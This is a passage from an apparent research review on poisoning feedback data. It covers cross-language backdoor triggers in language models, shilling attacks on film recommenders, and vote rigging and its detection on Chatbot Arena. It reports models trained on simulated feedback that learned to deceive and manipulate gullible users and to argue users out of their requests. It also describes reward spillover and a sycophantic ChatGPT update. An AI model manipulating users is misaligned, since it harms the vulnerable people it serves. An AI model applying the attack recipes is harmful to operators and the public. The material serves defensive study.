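Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025, *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*) found that poisoning transferred between languages much less consistently. They trained three open models to grade the toxicity of sentences in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese. They poisoned one language at a time by inserting the meaningless token "cf" into neutral sentences and labelling those sentences as toxic. They then added "cf" to neutral sentences in all six languages and counted how often each model rated them toxic.

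Their headline averages of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya include tests in the poisoned language. The table averages only the results for the other five languages.

| Model | 600 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 800 (3.3%) | 1,000 (4.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 58% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 11% | 9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2% | 1% | 1% |

In Gemma, transfer to other languages fell sharply when the number of poisoned examples rose from 800 to 1,000, even though the trigger still worked at least 72% of the time in the poisoned language. Perhaps the additional examples trained the model to respond to the trigger only in that language, but chance differences between training runs could also explain the drop. Either way, an attacker could not count on increasing transfer by adding more poisoned examples.

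The effect also depended on which language was poisoned. With 800 poisoned examples in English, Gemma misclassified 93% of the Hindi sentences that contained the trigger, but with the same number in Hindi, it misclassified no more than 2% of such sentences in any other language. If poisoned ratings worked the same way, a campaign in English could affect Hindi speakers far more than a campaign in Hindi would affect English speakers. The pattern was less clear in the other two models.

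In a replication, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer between languages. They trained three models with one to four billion weights on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. They poisoned 200 of the English or Chinese examples with mentions of McDonald's, either by inserting the name at random or by having GPT-5.1 work it into the answer naturally. In all 24 combinations of model, method and languages, the brand appeared in 0% of answers in the unpoisoned languages.

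This result is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because in some cases the attack barely worked even in the language of the poisoned data. After English poisoning, the larger Llama model mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of its English answers, which left almost nothing to transfer. Chinese poisoning worked better in Chinese, so the absence of transfer from Chinese is stronger evidence.

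The lack of a trigger may explain the poor results in English. Li and colleagues describe the poisoned answers but no trigger. In another of their experiments, an attack with no trigger put a brand name into 4% to 7% of answers after the team poisoned 10% of the data, while an attack with the programming language Python as its trigger topic succeeded in 64% to 72% of tests with 1% of the data poisoned.

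| Experiment | Languages in the training data | Poisoned examples | Trigger | Average success in unpoisoned languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TuBA*, BLOOM 7.1B | 12 | 2,000 of 60,000 | Translated sentence | 49–70%, depending on the attack |
| *TuBA*, GPT-4o | 1 | 20% | Translated sentence | About 99% |
| Beniwal and colleagues, 7–8B models | 6 | 600–1,000 (2.5–4.2%) | The token "cf" | 1–66% |
| Li and colleagues, 1–4B models | 3 | 200 of 6,000 | None described | 0% |

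The difference between BLOOM and the replication could come from the number of poisoned examples, which was ten times as high for BLOOM, or from the different models, triggers and languages. It cannot come from the share of poisoned examples, which was 3.3% in both.

### Do stronger multilingual models transfer more?

Li and colleagues suggest that their small models lacked the multilingual ability needed for transfer. The *TuBA* results offer some support for this. Refusals in the user's language were almost twice as common in the largest BLOOM model as in the smallest, which has 560 million weights. Poisoning in Chinese had an average success rate of 88.7% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 99.7% in the more capable GPT-4o.

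Other results don't fit this pattern. Aya Expanse, a model designed for multilingual use, showed almost no transfer, even though the trigger worked in the poisoned language in 51% to 94% of tests with 800 poisoned examples. Among the open models, Gemma generally showed the most transfer in both studies that tested it, although it was trained mainly on English. Llama 3 outperforms Gemma on several public benchmarks, but two of the *TuBA* attacks succeeded on it less than 12% of the time. These low rates are partly due to how success was measured, because the tests of those attacks checked for an English response and Llama 3 often gave the harmful answer in the user's language instead.

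A model probably needs some ability in both languages before a behaviour can pass between them, which would explain BLOOM's poor transfer to languages missing from its pretraining. But when the trigger was any question about sports, BLOOM produced the planted insult in 78% of German answers and 98.5% of Japanese ones, even though both languages were missing from its pretraining. Multilingual ability is not enough by itself, since a model that handles several languages well may also distinguish between them well. An operator would have to test its own model, because neither the model's size nor its language skills reliably predict whether a behaviour will transfer.

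### Preferences and rewards that cross languages

None of these attacks used ratings, unlike the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the attacker wrote prompts and voted on the model's answers. The closest evidence on preference tuning concerns harmless preferences. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) trained Aya 23, an eight-billion-parameter model for 23 languages, on English preferences covering about 50,000 prompts. A reward model, rather than people, had chosen the better answer to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the new model's answers with the original's.

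The researchers tried both Direct Preference Optimization, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs, and online reinforcement learning, which uses answers the model writes during training. The table shows the new model's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Training method | Lead in English | Average lead in the 22 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | 18.5 points | 2 points |
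| Online reinforcement learning | 9 points | 7 points |

About a ninth of the English improvement carried over to the other languages when training used fixed pairs, compared with roughly three quarters when training was online. These fractions are rough because the English test had only 200 prompts, but they suggest that an operator's training method affects how much ratings in one language affect the model in others.

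Training on preferences in several languages increased the spread to others. When Dang and colleagues divided the same number of prompts among five languages, the online method's lead in the 18 languages left out of the preference data rose to 19 points. A campaign that submitted ratings in several languages might likewise affect other languages more than a campaign in one language. But these preferences rewarded generally better answers, which are useful in any language, so the result doesn't show that a preference for one false claim would spread as easily.

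Newer work confirms that rewards in one language can change a model's performance in others, for better or worse. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on logic and maths puzzles in 11 languages, one language at a time, with software checking the answers. Training in Spanish raised scores on the French puzzles by 24.6 percentage points, almost as much as training in French did (25.6 points). Scores on the Swahili puzzles rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili, but by no more than 20.5 after training in any other language.

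After training in Swahili or Telugu, three of the Qwen3 models got much worse at puzzles with English content, which were outside their training. Their performance in the training language held up. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their reward measured correct answers rather than human approval. Even so, an operator that checked only the language of the feedback would have missed the damage.

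Developers often want preferences to transfer between languages because they have few ratings in most of them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes training methods meant to carry safe behaviour from one language to another. However, *CAPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual preferences, warns that transfer from a dominant language often carries over that language's biases. No one has tested whether these training methods would also carry over a planted falsehood.

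### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a reward's effects spreading beyond their intended setting in a deployed model is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the habit developed. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI saw a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

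OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In training, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage Nerdy's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words.

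OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. If mentions had tripled in Nerdy answers, for example, they would also have roughly tripled in other answers, though from a much lower starting point.

Reusing the model's own answers may have spread the habit further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

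This case shows that a reward applied to only a small part of a deployed system can affect the rest of it. It was not an attack, since OpenAI designed the reward and no group of users manipulated it, and the company compared personalities rather than languages. A preference that users reward only in Danish might spread to other languages in a similar way, particularly if the developer reuses the model's answers as training examples. But a false claim about a Danish politician would rarely come up in other languages, unlike a metaphor, which fits into almost any conversation.

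### Harm that stays with one group

Poisoning that doesn't spread to other users may be harder to find. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed how a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently. Williams and colleagues trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in simulated conversations about therapy, bookings, risky personal choices and politics. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation out of ten. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained on these votes with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization.

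When all the simulated users were willing to reward harmful behaviour, the models reliably learned to lie and manipulate. The researchers then made most users independent-minded and described the rest as gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. It treated the gullible users about as badly as when they made up a much larger share of users.

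Standard tests mostly missed the problem. In the therapy and booking scenarios with both kinds of user, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity stayed about the same after training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data rarely helped. Using another model to reject harmful conversations only partly worked. In the booking scenario, this stopped the trained model from falsely claiming to have made a booking, but the model then tried to persuade users that they didn't want one.

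The users in this experiment were simulated, and nobody coordinated their votes. Real people might reward manipulation less consistently. But a model can detect the language of a question at least as easily as a user's gullibility, so votes from one language community could plausibly train it to behave differently only towards that community. Poisoned examples in African American Vernacular English similarly made one model behave differently in the dialect than in standard English.

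Averages can hide such a change. Suppose an operator tests a new version on 10,000 questions, 50 of them in the affected language. If poisoning makes 40 of those 50 answers false, the overall error rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. If the poisoning affects only answers about one border dispute, the 50 questions may include none about it.

Translating an English test into more languages helps only to a point. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, found that attempts to get harmful answers from three large models succeeded much more often in Indic languages than in English. They concluded that translated tests are necessary but insufficient, because harmful intent can take a different form in another language. A translated test would also have no questions about a local dispute unless the English version included them.

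Some newer studies test for harm in particular places or groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments that measured changes in the beliefs and behaviour of people in the United States, Britain and India. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which cites Williams and colleagues, examines how to measure and detect manipulation that exploits users' vulnerabilities. To find poisoning in one language, an operator would also need to compare old and new versions of its model in that language, using questions from people who know which local subjects a campaign might target.

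## What have fake ratings done to recommender systems and leaderboards?

In experiments, small numbers of fake ratings have greatly changed the results of both recommender systems and leaderboards. Adding 100 fake users to 7,463 real ones raised a film recommender's predicted ratings for targeted films by an average of 1.3 points on a five-point scale. In simulations of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, several hundred to a few thousand false votes could change the order of the top models.

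Researchers have studied attacks on recommenders for over two decades, so there is much more evidence about them than about attacks on language models. But recommenders and leaderboards work differently from chatbots, and most of the figures come from tests in which researchers added fake ratings to copies of real data rather than to live sites.

### How fake users change a prediction

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a person will like something from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested a version that had run for several years on MovieLens, their research group's film site. To predict a user's rating of a film, it looks for other people who have rated that film and whose past ratings correlate with the user's own. It takes the 20 most similar people, the user's "neighbours",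 and calculates:

predicted rating = a + Σ w(r − m) / Σ w

Here a is the user's average rating. For each neighbour, r is the rating they gave the film, m is their average rating, and w is their similarity to the user. Subtracting m adjusts for people who rate everything generously.

Suppose Amina's average rating is 3 and she has two neighbours. Ben, whose similarity to her is 0.8, has an average of 4 but gave the film a 2. Carla, whose similarity is 0.4, has an average of 3 and gave the film a 3. The prediction for Amina is 3 + (0.8 × −2 + 0.4 × 0)/1.2, or about 1.7, so the site won't recommend the film to her. An attacker then adds two accounts, each with a similarity of 0.9, an average of 3 and a rating of 5 for the film. The prediction rises to 3 + (−1.6 + 0 + 1.8 + 1.8)/3, or about 3.7. If the attacker adds enough such accounts to push Ben and Carla out of Amina's neighbourhood, the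 prediction reaches 5.

The attacker has to make the fake accounts resemble Amina's. An account that rated only the target film would have no other films in common with hers, so the system could not count it as similar. A fake profile therefore rates many other films, and gives the target the highest possible rating to promote it (a "push" attack) or the lowest to demote it (a "nuke" attack). The three classic kinds of profile differ in how they rate the other films.

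| Profile | Ratings of other films | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average |
| Average | Scattered around each film's own average | The average for every film |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for a few hits, random ratings for some others | Which films are popular |

Average profiles work better than random ones because they follow general taste more closely. They also require little research, since many sites display each item's average rating, according to the textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*. Bandwagon profiles exploit the fact that a few hits receive most of the ratings. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024), early research focused on simple hand-made profiles, such as random and average ones, and more sophisticated attacks followed.

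### The first measurements

Lam and Riedl used about a million MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films. They chose 22 target films, ranging from unreleased titles to old favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who had rated every film on the site. They also tested an item-based method, which compares films instead of people and predicts Amina's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films. The table shows how much the push attacks raised the average prediction for the target films.

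| Fake users | Profile | Rise with the user-based method | Rise with the item-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Random | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 100 | Random | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 25 | Average | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 100 | Average | 1.30 | 0.47 |

The effect on recommendations was even larger. The 40 films that the user-based method ranked highest for a typical user included an average of 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11.5 after 100 average profiles were added. A demotion attack of the same size cut the target films' appearances by 75%. When Lam and Riedl increased the neighbourhood from 20 people to 500 in some of the tests, the system became slightly easier to manipulate.

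The item-based method probably resisted better because it bases its predictions on Amina's own ratings, which fake users cannot change, though they can change which films the system treats as similar. Its response was still hard to predict. After 100 random profiles were added to demote the target films, those films appeared in its top 40 more than four times as often as before. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain this.

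Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the user-based method's recommendations. Similarly, in a small language, subjects with few honest votes are the most exposed to poisoning. Lam and Riedl advised operators to get a new film's first ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics.

The attacks barely changed standard measures of quality. The recommender's average error on ordinary predictions rose by at most 0.023 points, because the attacks affected only 22 of 3,404 films. An operator who watched only average error could have missed an attack that filled a quarter of users' top 40 with the attacker's films. These fake users would have been easy to find, since no real person rates every film on a site, but Lam and Riedl expected real attackers to be subtler.

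They also looked for signs that anyone was promoting new films on MovieLens this way, after a long-standing user became convinced of it, but found none. Amazon, however, had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice by then.

### Attacks on one group of users

The item-based method's advantage shrank when researchers designed an attack for it. In *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues aimed the attack at people who liked horror films. Each fake profile gave top ratings to the film being promoted and to horror favourites such as *Psycho* and *Jaws*, and the lowest rating to the other films it rated. The item-based method then treated the promoted film as similar to the horror films and recommended it to people who had rated those films highly.

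Researchers added about ten fake profiles to a MovieLens dataset with 943 users. The item-based method's predicted ratings for horror fans rose by about 0.6 points, but the attack had no remarkable effect when averaged over all users. Such an average could likewise hide a campaign aimed at one language community.

*Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), a later study by Mobasher and colleagues, extensively simulated old and new attacks. It concluded that user-based and item-based methods were both highly vulnerable to particular attacks, and that hybrids of different methods might be more resistant. These findings weaken the earlier advice to prefer the item-based method, which had seemed safe mainly against attacks designed for the user-based one.

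Newer recommenders are still vulnerable to fake ratings. *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability*, a recent comparison of three methods on Amazon electronics ratings, found that a neural network predicted ratings accurately but was susceptible to poisoning. A simpler, more interpretable method predicted poorly, and its explanations were also fragile. The comparison covered only electronics and did not measure how often such attacks happen.

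### Finding fake profiles by their similarity

Fake profiles that a program generates from one template tend to resemble each other more than real people's profiles do. Some detection methods look for this resemblance by applying principal component analysis to a table of users and their ratings, which reduces the table to the few patterns that explain most of its variation. Profiles that strongly correlate with each other form a cluster, which the operator can then examine or exclude.

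This approach is appealing because it does not need known examples of fakes. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, wrote that existing detectors required a lot of training data and had low precision, meaning that many of the users they flagged were honest. Mehta developed two statistical methods that exploited the structure of fake profiles directly, and reported high accuracy in experiments.

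Attackers can respond by making their fake profiles less alike, so that they are harder to detect with methods that look for strong correlation between profiles. Cheng and Hurley described attacks with diverse and disguised profiles in an abstract for a 2009 session at the ACM RecSys conference.

Other detectors examine each profile by itself. Williams and colleagues took the difference between each of a user's ratings and the item's average, divided it by the number of ratings the item had received, and added up the results. A rating of 5 for a film that averages 2 adds 0.3 to the total if ten people have rated the film, but only 0.003 if a thousand have. The measure therefore gives most weight to unusual opinions about obscure films, where fake ratings do the most damage. An honest fan of obscure films could also score highly, so the team used the measure alongside other signs to train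 a program to tell attack profiles from genuine ones.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen at random. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted for the better answer. It then combines everyone's votes using the Bradley–Terry method, which Meta used to score the helpfulness of individual answers. Arena calculates one rating for each model, and the probability that model A beats model B is:

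1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of contests between them, and a model rated 10 points above is expected to win 51.4%. Models with neighbouring ranks can have almost equal ratings, so a modest number of one-sided votes may swap them. A high rank is also good publicity, which gives companies and their supporters a reason to cheat.

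Anonymity is supposed to prevent this, because a visitor who does not know which model wrote an answer cannot deliberately favour it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that the answers often reveal which model wrote them. The simplest method, asking "Who are you?", identified the maker or model family more than 90% of the time for every model tested. Arena already discarded votes from conversations in which a model revealed its name, so the team also built a less obvious detector.

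Researchers collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to each of 200 prompts in every category they tested. For each prompt and target model, they trained a simple classifier that used only how often each word appeared in an answer. With ordinary English prompts, it distinguished the target from other models 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models they compared in detail. Accuracy exceeded 95% with the best prompts, which tended to involve specialised tasks such as mathematics or languages other than English. Voters who use another language may therefore find it easier to identify the site's anonymous models.

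Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack using about 1.7 million real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker voted only when a classifier identified the target model, and the classifier was wrong 5% of the time. The table includes both the votes cast and the prompts submitted while the attacker waited for the target to appear.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
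| Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o, from 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Llama 13B, from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

GPT-4o was hard to dislodge partly because it already had 77,509 votes, while the lowest-ranked model had only 2,443. As with films, a long record of honest ratings offers some protection. Prompt counts are a better guide than vote counts to how visible an attack would be. Submitting 45,000 prompts would probably attract attention unless the attacker spread them over many accounts, whereas casting 696 votes sounds inconspicuous.

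### Changing a model's rank without voting on it

An attacker can avoid most of this waiting by voting in other models' contests. In the Bradley–Terry method, each model's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, which depend on their own opponents' ratings. Suppose model B has beaten model A in 60 of 100 contests. The target, T, has faced only A, and each has won half of their contests, so their ratings are equal. Both are ln(60/40), or 0.41, below B's on the logarithmic scale. If an attacker adds 40 false wins for A over B, A leads their contests by 80 to 60, and its rating rises to 0.29 above B's. T's rating rises with A's, so T overtakes B without any new votes on T.

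*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who tries to identify both models in every contest and votes for the outcome that would most help the target model. One version of the attack calculates that outcome from the full history of past votes, while the other needs only the ratings on the public leaderboard.

They tested both versions on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. Adding 20,000 new votes raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the target's contests. In a further test, the new votes raised the target model by five or six places even though the site never showed it.

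Min and colleagues conclude that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, although most of their main experiments used 20,000. They count every contest the attacker enters. Huang and colleagues' figure of roughly a thousand votes excludes contests where the attacker found no target and abstained, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

These results assumed that the attacker always knew which models were competing. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 historical votes in English, the attacker had to identify the models with a classifier. The average gain fell to about five places when the attack used the vote history and three when it used only public ratings. Both teams ran their attacks offline, and Arena's developers told Huang and colleagues they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

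### What an attack on the leaderboard costs

Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack with this formula:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions the attack requires, and m is the number each account can take before the site stops it. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Collecting the answers for the detector cost at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts. Without any defences, one account could take all N actions and each would cost almost nothing, so the $440 would be nearly the entire cost.

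If an attack needs 45,000 actions, lowering the limit on each account from 100 actions to ten raises the number of accounts the attacker needs from 450 to 4,500. Requiring a login through an email address, phone number or social media profile raises the price of each account. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to stop automated programs, raises the price of each action. Honest visitors usually have an email address or phone number already, but some may behave differently or stop voting if they are no longer anonymous.

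Huang and colleagues also proposed that Arena could ignore previously used prompts or give them less weight. If an attacker had to train a new detector for each prompt at $2.20, 45,000 prompts would cost about $99,000. This may overestimate the protection, because an attacker could use one classifier on many new prompts without paying to train a detector for each. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to recognise 25 models, and it identified the right one about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen.

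### Tests for suspicious voters

Another defence is to check whether a user votes like an ordinary visitor. In Huang and colleagues' first test, the operator uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary visitor would be to make each of the user's choices. The operator multiplies these probabilities to get L, the likelihood of the user's entire record, and calculates the test statistic, −2 ln L. The operator then simulates many honest voters and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them score at least as high. The test detected attackers who always supported the target and voted at random in other contests. It failed against attackers who followed the public leaderboard when the target was absent, because their votes resembled everyone else's.

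The second test sets a trap for people who copy the leaderboard. The operator adds random noise to the ratings it publishes but keeps the true ones. It then calculates a likelihood ratio:

Λ = probability of the votes if the user follows the altered ratings / probability of the votes if the user is honest

Suppose honest visitors prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the altered ratings imply 40%. The ratio of how likely a user's votes are for a copier to how likely they are for an honest visitor is multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, with each vote for B and divided by 1.5 with each vote for A. A user who chooses B in 15 of 20 such contests has a ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58. Adding less noise to the ratings weakens the test. If the true figure is 52% and the altered one 48%, the same 20 votes give a ratio of only about 2.2.

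In simulations, more noise made copiers easier to detect but also moved more models out of their proper places on the leaderboard. A chatbot operator would not face this trade-off, because it has no public ranking of answers for attackers to copy.

Min and colleagues found further ways around such defences. The first test detected the version of their attack that used the vote history. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that used only public ratings was hard to detect even without this change.

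They also tried discarding every vote against a model whose past results gave it at least a 70% chance of winning. Their attacks still raised the target by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest filter they tried. The 70% filter would also have removed honest votes, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time.

Both teams warned Arena in 2024, and Huang's team worked with its developers on countermeasures. Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how quickly people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. Arena was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA when Huang and colleagues published their study. They expect these measures to make an attack much more expensive but not to stop a rich attacker, who could hire many real people to vote. The mass ratings of apps and games by angry users suggest that a national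 campaign may not have to pay its voters.

### What carries over to language models

A false rating on MovieLens applies to one film but can also influence predictions for others. The operator can list every rating that contributed to a prediction, delete the fake accounts and recalculate. Arena's votes have more indirect effects, since a vote on two models can move a third in the ranking, but the operator can still recompute it without the suspicious votes and see exactly what changes.

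A language model generalises from a vote to questions that nobody has rated. The effects can be narrower than the attacker intended, as with the false facts in the MIT experiment, or broader, as with the slurs in the dialect experiment. An operator who finds a strange answer cannot simply look up the votes behind it, and would have to retrain the model without those votes to see what it would have written.

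Attackers would also have less need to imitate real users when they target preference tuning. In collaborative filtering, a fake user has influence only if the system considers them similar to real users. Common preference-tuning methods do not compare voters in this way, so a new account that has rated nothing else can carry as much weight as any other unless the operator limits it. Imitating ordinary users would help an attacker only to avoid detection.

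Detecting fake raters by correlating their ratings is harder with chatbots, because the method depends on many people rating the same items. Thousands of MovieLens users have rated the same popular film, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each conversation, so two users rarely rate identical text. An operator could group answers by the claim they make, such as which country a disputed province belongs to, and look for accounts that vote alike across several claims. The operator would need a program or reviewer that can recognise the same claim in different words, and may have neither for a small language.

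## Can operators tell a campaign from honest disagreement?

Operators can only partly tell a campaign from honest disagreement. They can sometimes show that one person ran hundreds of accounts, or that a crowd arrived right after a call for votes. It is much harder to judge a group of real people who each cast one sincere vote. Even in the easier cases, operators need to know how honest users behave, and honest ratings change from month to month and differ between languages.

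### Signs of coordination

The most obvious sign is a burst of similar ratings in a short time, but news causes bursts too. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a user who felt a strong earthquake and asked an assistant where the epicentre was. The assistant named a weaker earthquake in a different place and, when the user questioned this, insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. Thousands of people in one region could ask the same thing within an hour and downvote the same wrong answer. Their votes would share a language, a subject and a time, as a campaign's would.

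Technical faults have a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a bug on 20 February 2024 made the model choose slightly wrong numbers in the step that selects words, so its answers made no sense. A bad update can also bring a burst of approval. For example, users in the A/B test liked the sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. An operator can check the time of a burst against its record of updates, and a fault will often show up in many languages at once. Holidays are harder to allow for because they change who is online and what people ask about, and some, such as Ramadan and the Lunar New Year, fall on different dates each year.

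New accounts are suspicious because a group that relies on Sybil accounts has to create them. But a launch in a new country or a television report also brings in new users, and their honest votes differ from those of regulars. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors can also vote that both answers are bad. Within the same month, voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely than others to do so.

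On 7 August 2024, the site's daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 8.7 percentage points. A new top-rated model had just arrived, which may explain the extra visitors. Someone who saw only the numbers could easily have taken the change for brigading.

A third sign is a run of nearly identical prompts, which members of a campaign might copy from a forum post, but honest users also repeat each other. About 9% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied were on responses to prompts the site had flagged as recurring very often. A prompt's content is more revealing than its frequency. The attack by Hillel and colleagues needs a prompt that leads the model to make the false claim in some responses but not others. Few people would write such a prompt about a border dispute for everyday reasons, though a researcher or a curious user might.

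Accounts that repeatedly vote alike may be coordinated, or their users may simply have learned the same history at school. Suppose 90% of a country's users prefer the same answer to each of five questions about its borders. Two users picked at random agree on any one question with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If the questions are independent, they agree on all five with probability 0.82⁵, or about 37%. If opinion on each question splits 60 to 40 instead, the figure falls to about 4%. Voting alike is therefore good evidence of coordination only on subjects that divide honest users, and honest users from the same country often agree most about national disputes.

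Very active voters are not necessarily suspicious either. The busiest 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes in the Arena study. The site based these identifiers on network addresses, so many people at one university could appear as a single, very active voter.

The strongest sign of a campaign is a public call to take part, like the one that preceded the obscene Turkish translations on Facebook, but the wording of the call matters. Sunbird AI publicly invited Ugandans to find faults in its models and report what they saw, which is different from giving people the prompts and telling them which answer to approve. A call also doesn't prove that everyone who voted afterwards was responding to it, because some would have voted anyway and news of the call may bring out its opponents.

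### Individual ratings are hard to interpret

An operator needs to know what normal ratings look like before it can call a group's ratings abnormal. Many normal ratings differ from a reviewer's judgment of the same answer. When Meta opened a chatbot to the public in 2022, paid reviewers disagreed with 30% of users' likes and 21% of their dislikes, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). An operator that treated every such disagreement as a sign of manipulation would suspect a large share of its ordinary users.

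Feedback in words is no easier to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the messages in 109 real conversations by whether they contained feedback on the model's previous answer. For about half of the conversations, two of the researchers labelled the same messages separately. Their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages with feedback when given the same task, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. Current models would probably do better, but the researchers' disagreements suggest that some messages are ambiguous to any reader.

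In the same conversations, praise was rare and complaints were common later on. So if speakers of one language tend to have longer chats, they may leave more negative feedback even if the answers are just as good.

Liu and colleagues also found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Users can therefore reward the same kind of bad answer without coordinating.

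Politeness adds another difficulty. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model wrote 6,506 imaginary user reactions and then interpreted them. It mistook about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval. The figure may not hold for real users, but an operator that relied on such a model could easily overestimate satisfaction in a language whose speakers complain indirectly, and then misread blunter complaints as a sudden change of mood.

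### Honest standards rise at different speeds

Averages over many votes hide this noise, but they can drift. Chen and colleagues looked only at models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. When the same two models were compared again, the share of voters who rejected both rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all seven of the most common languages, but at different rates.

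| Language | Average share of "both are bad" votes | Rise per month, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 15.8% | 3.75 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | 18.6% | 2.38 | 0.33 |
| Russian | 19.0% | 1.78 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 15.4% | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| German | 16.4% | 1.59 | 0.33 |
| English | 17.2% | 1.53 | 0.15 |
| Japanese | 16.0% | 1.52 | 0.43 |

Korean and Japanese voters rejected both answers about equally often on average, but at these rates of change the Korean share would rise by 22.5 points in six months and the Japanese share by 9.1 points. An operator that expected Korean ratings to drift like Japanese ones would conclude that something had gone wrong in Korea. The gap between the two rates is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is somewhat less certain than that figure suggests because these two languages were picked as the extremes out of seven.

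A campaign is unlikely to have caused the rise, because the rise appeared for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes to test, and within the records of individual voters. Chen and colleagues think people became harder to please as better models came out, but could not separate this effect from other influences that grew over the same months.

Votes from the same week also tended to be correlated. When the researchers allowed for this, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18. A detector that treated every vote as independent would therefore underestimate how much honest ratings vary from week to week and raise too many false alarms.

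The study also suggests a way to tell a campaign from a general change in mood. In 2024, voters who chose between two answers favoured the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning, so comparisons were steadier than outright rejections. An operator could check whether users had started to prefer a different answer or had become harsher about both.

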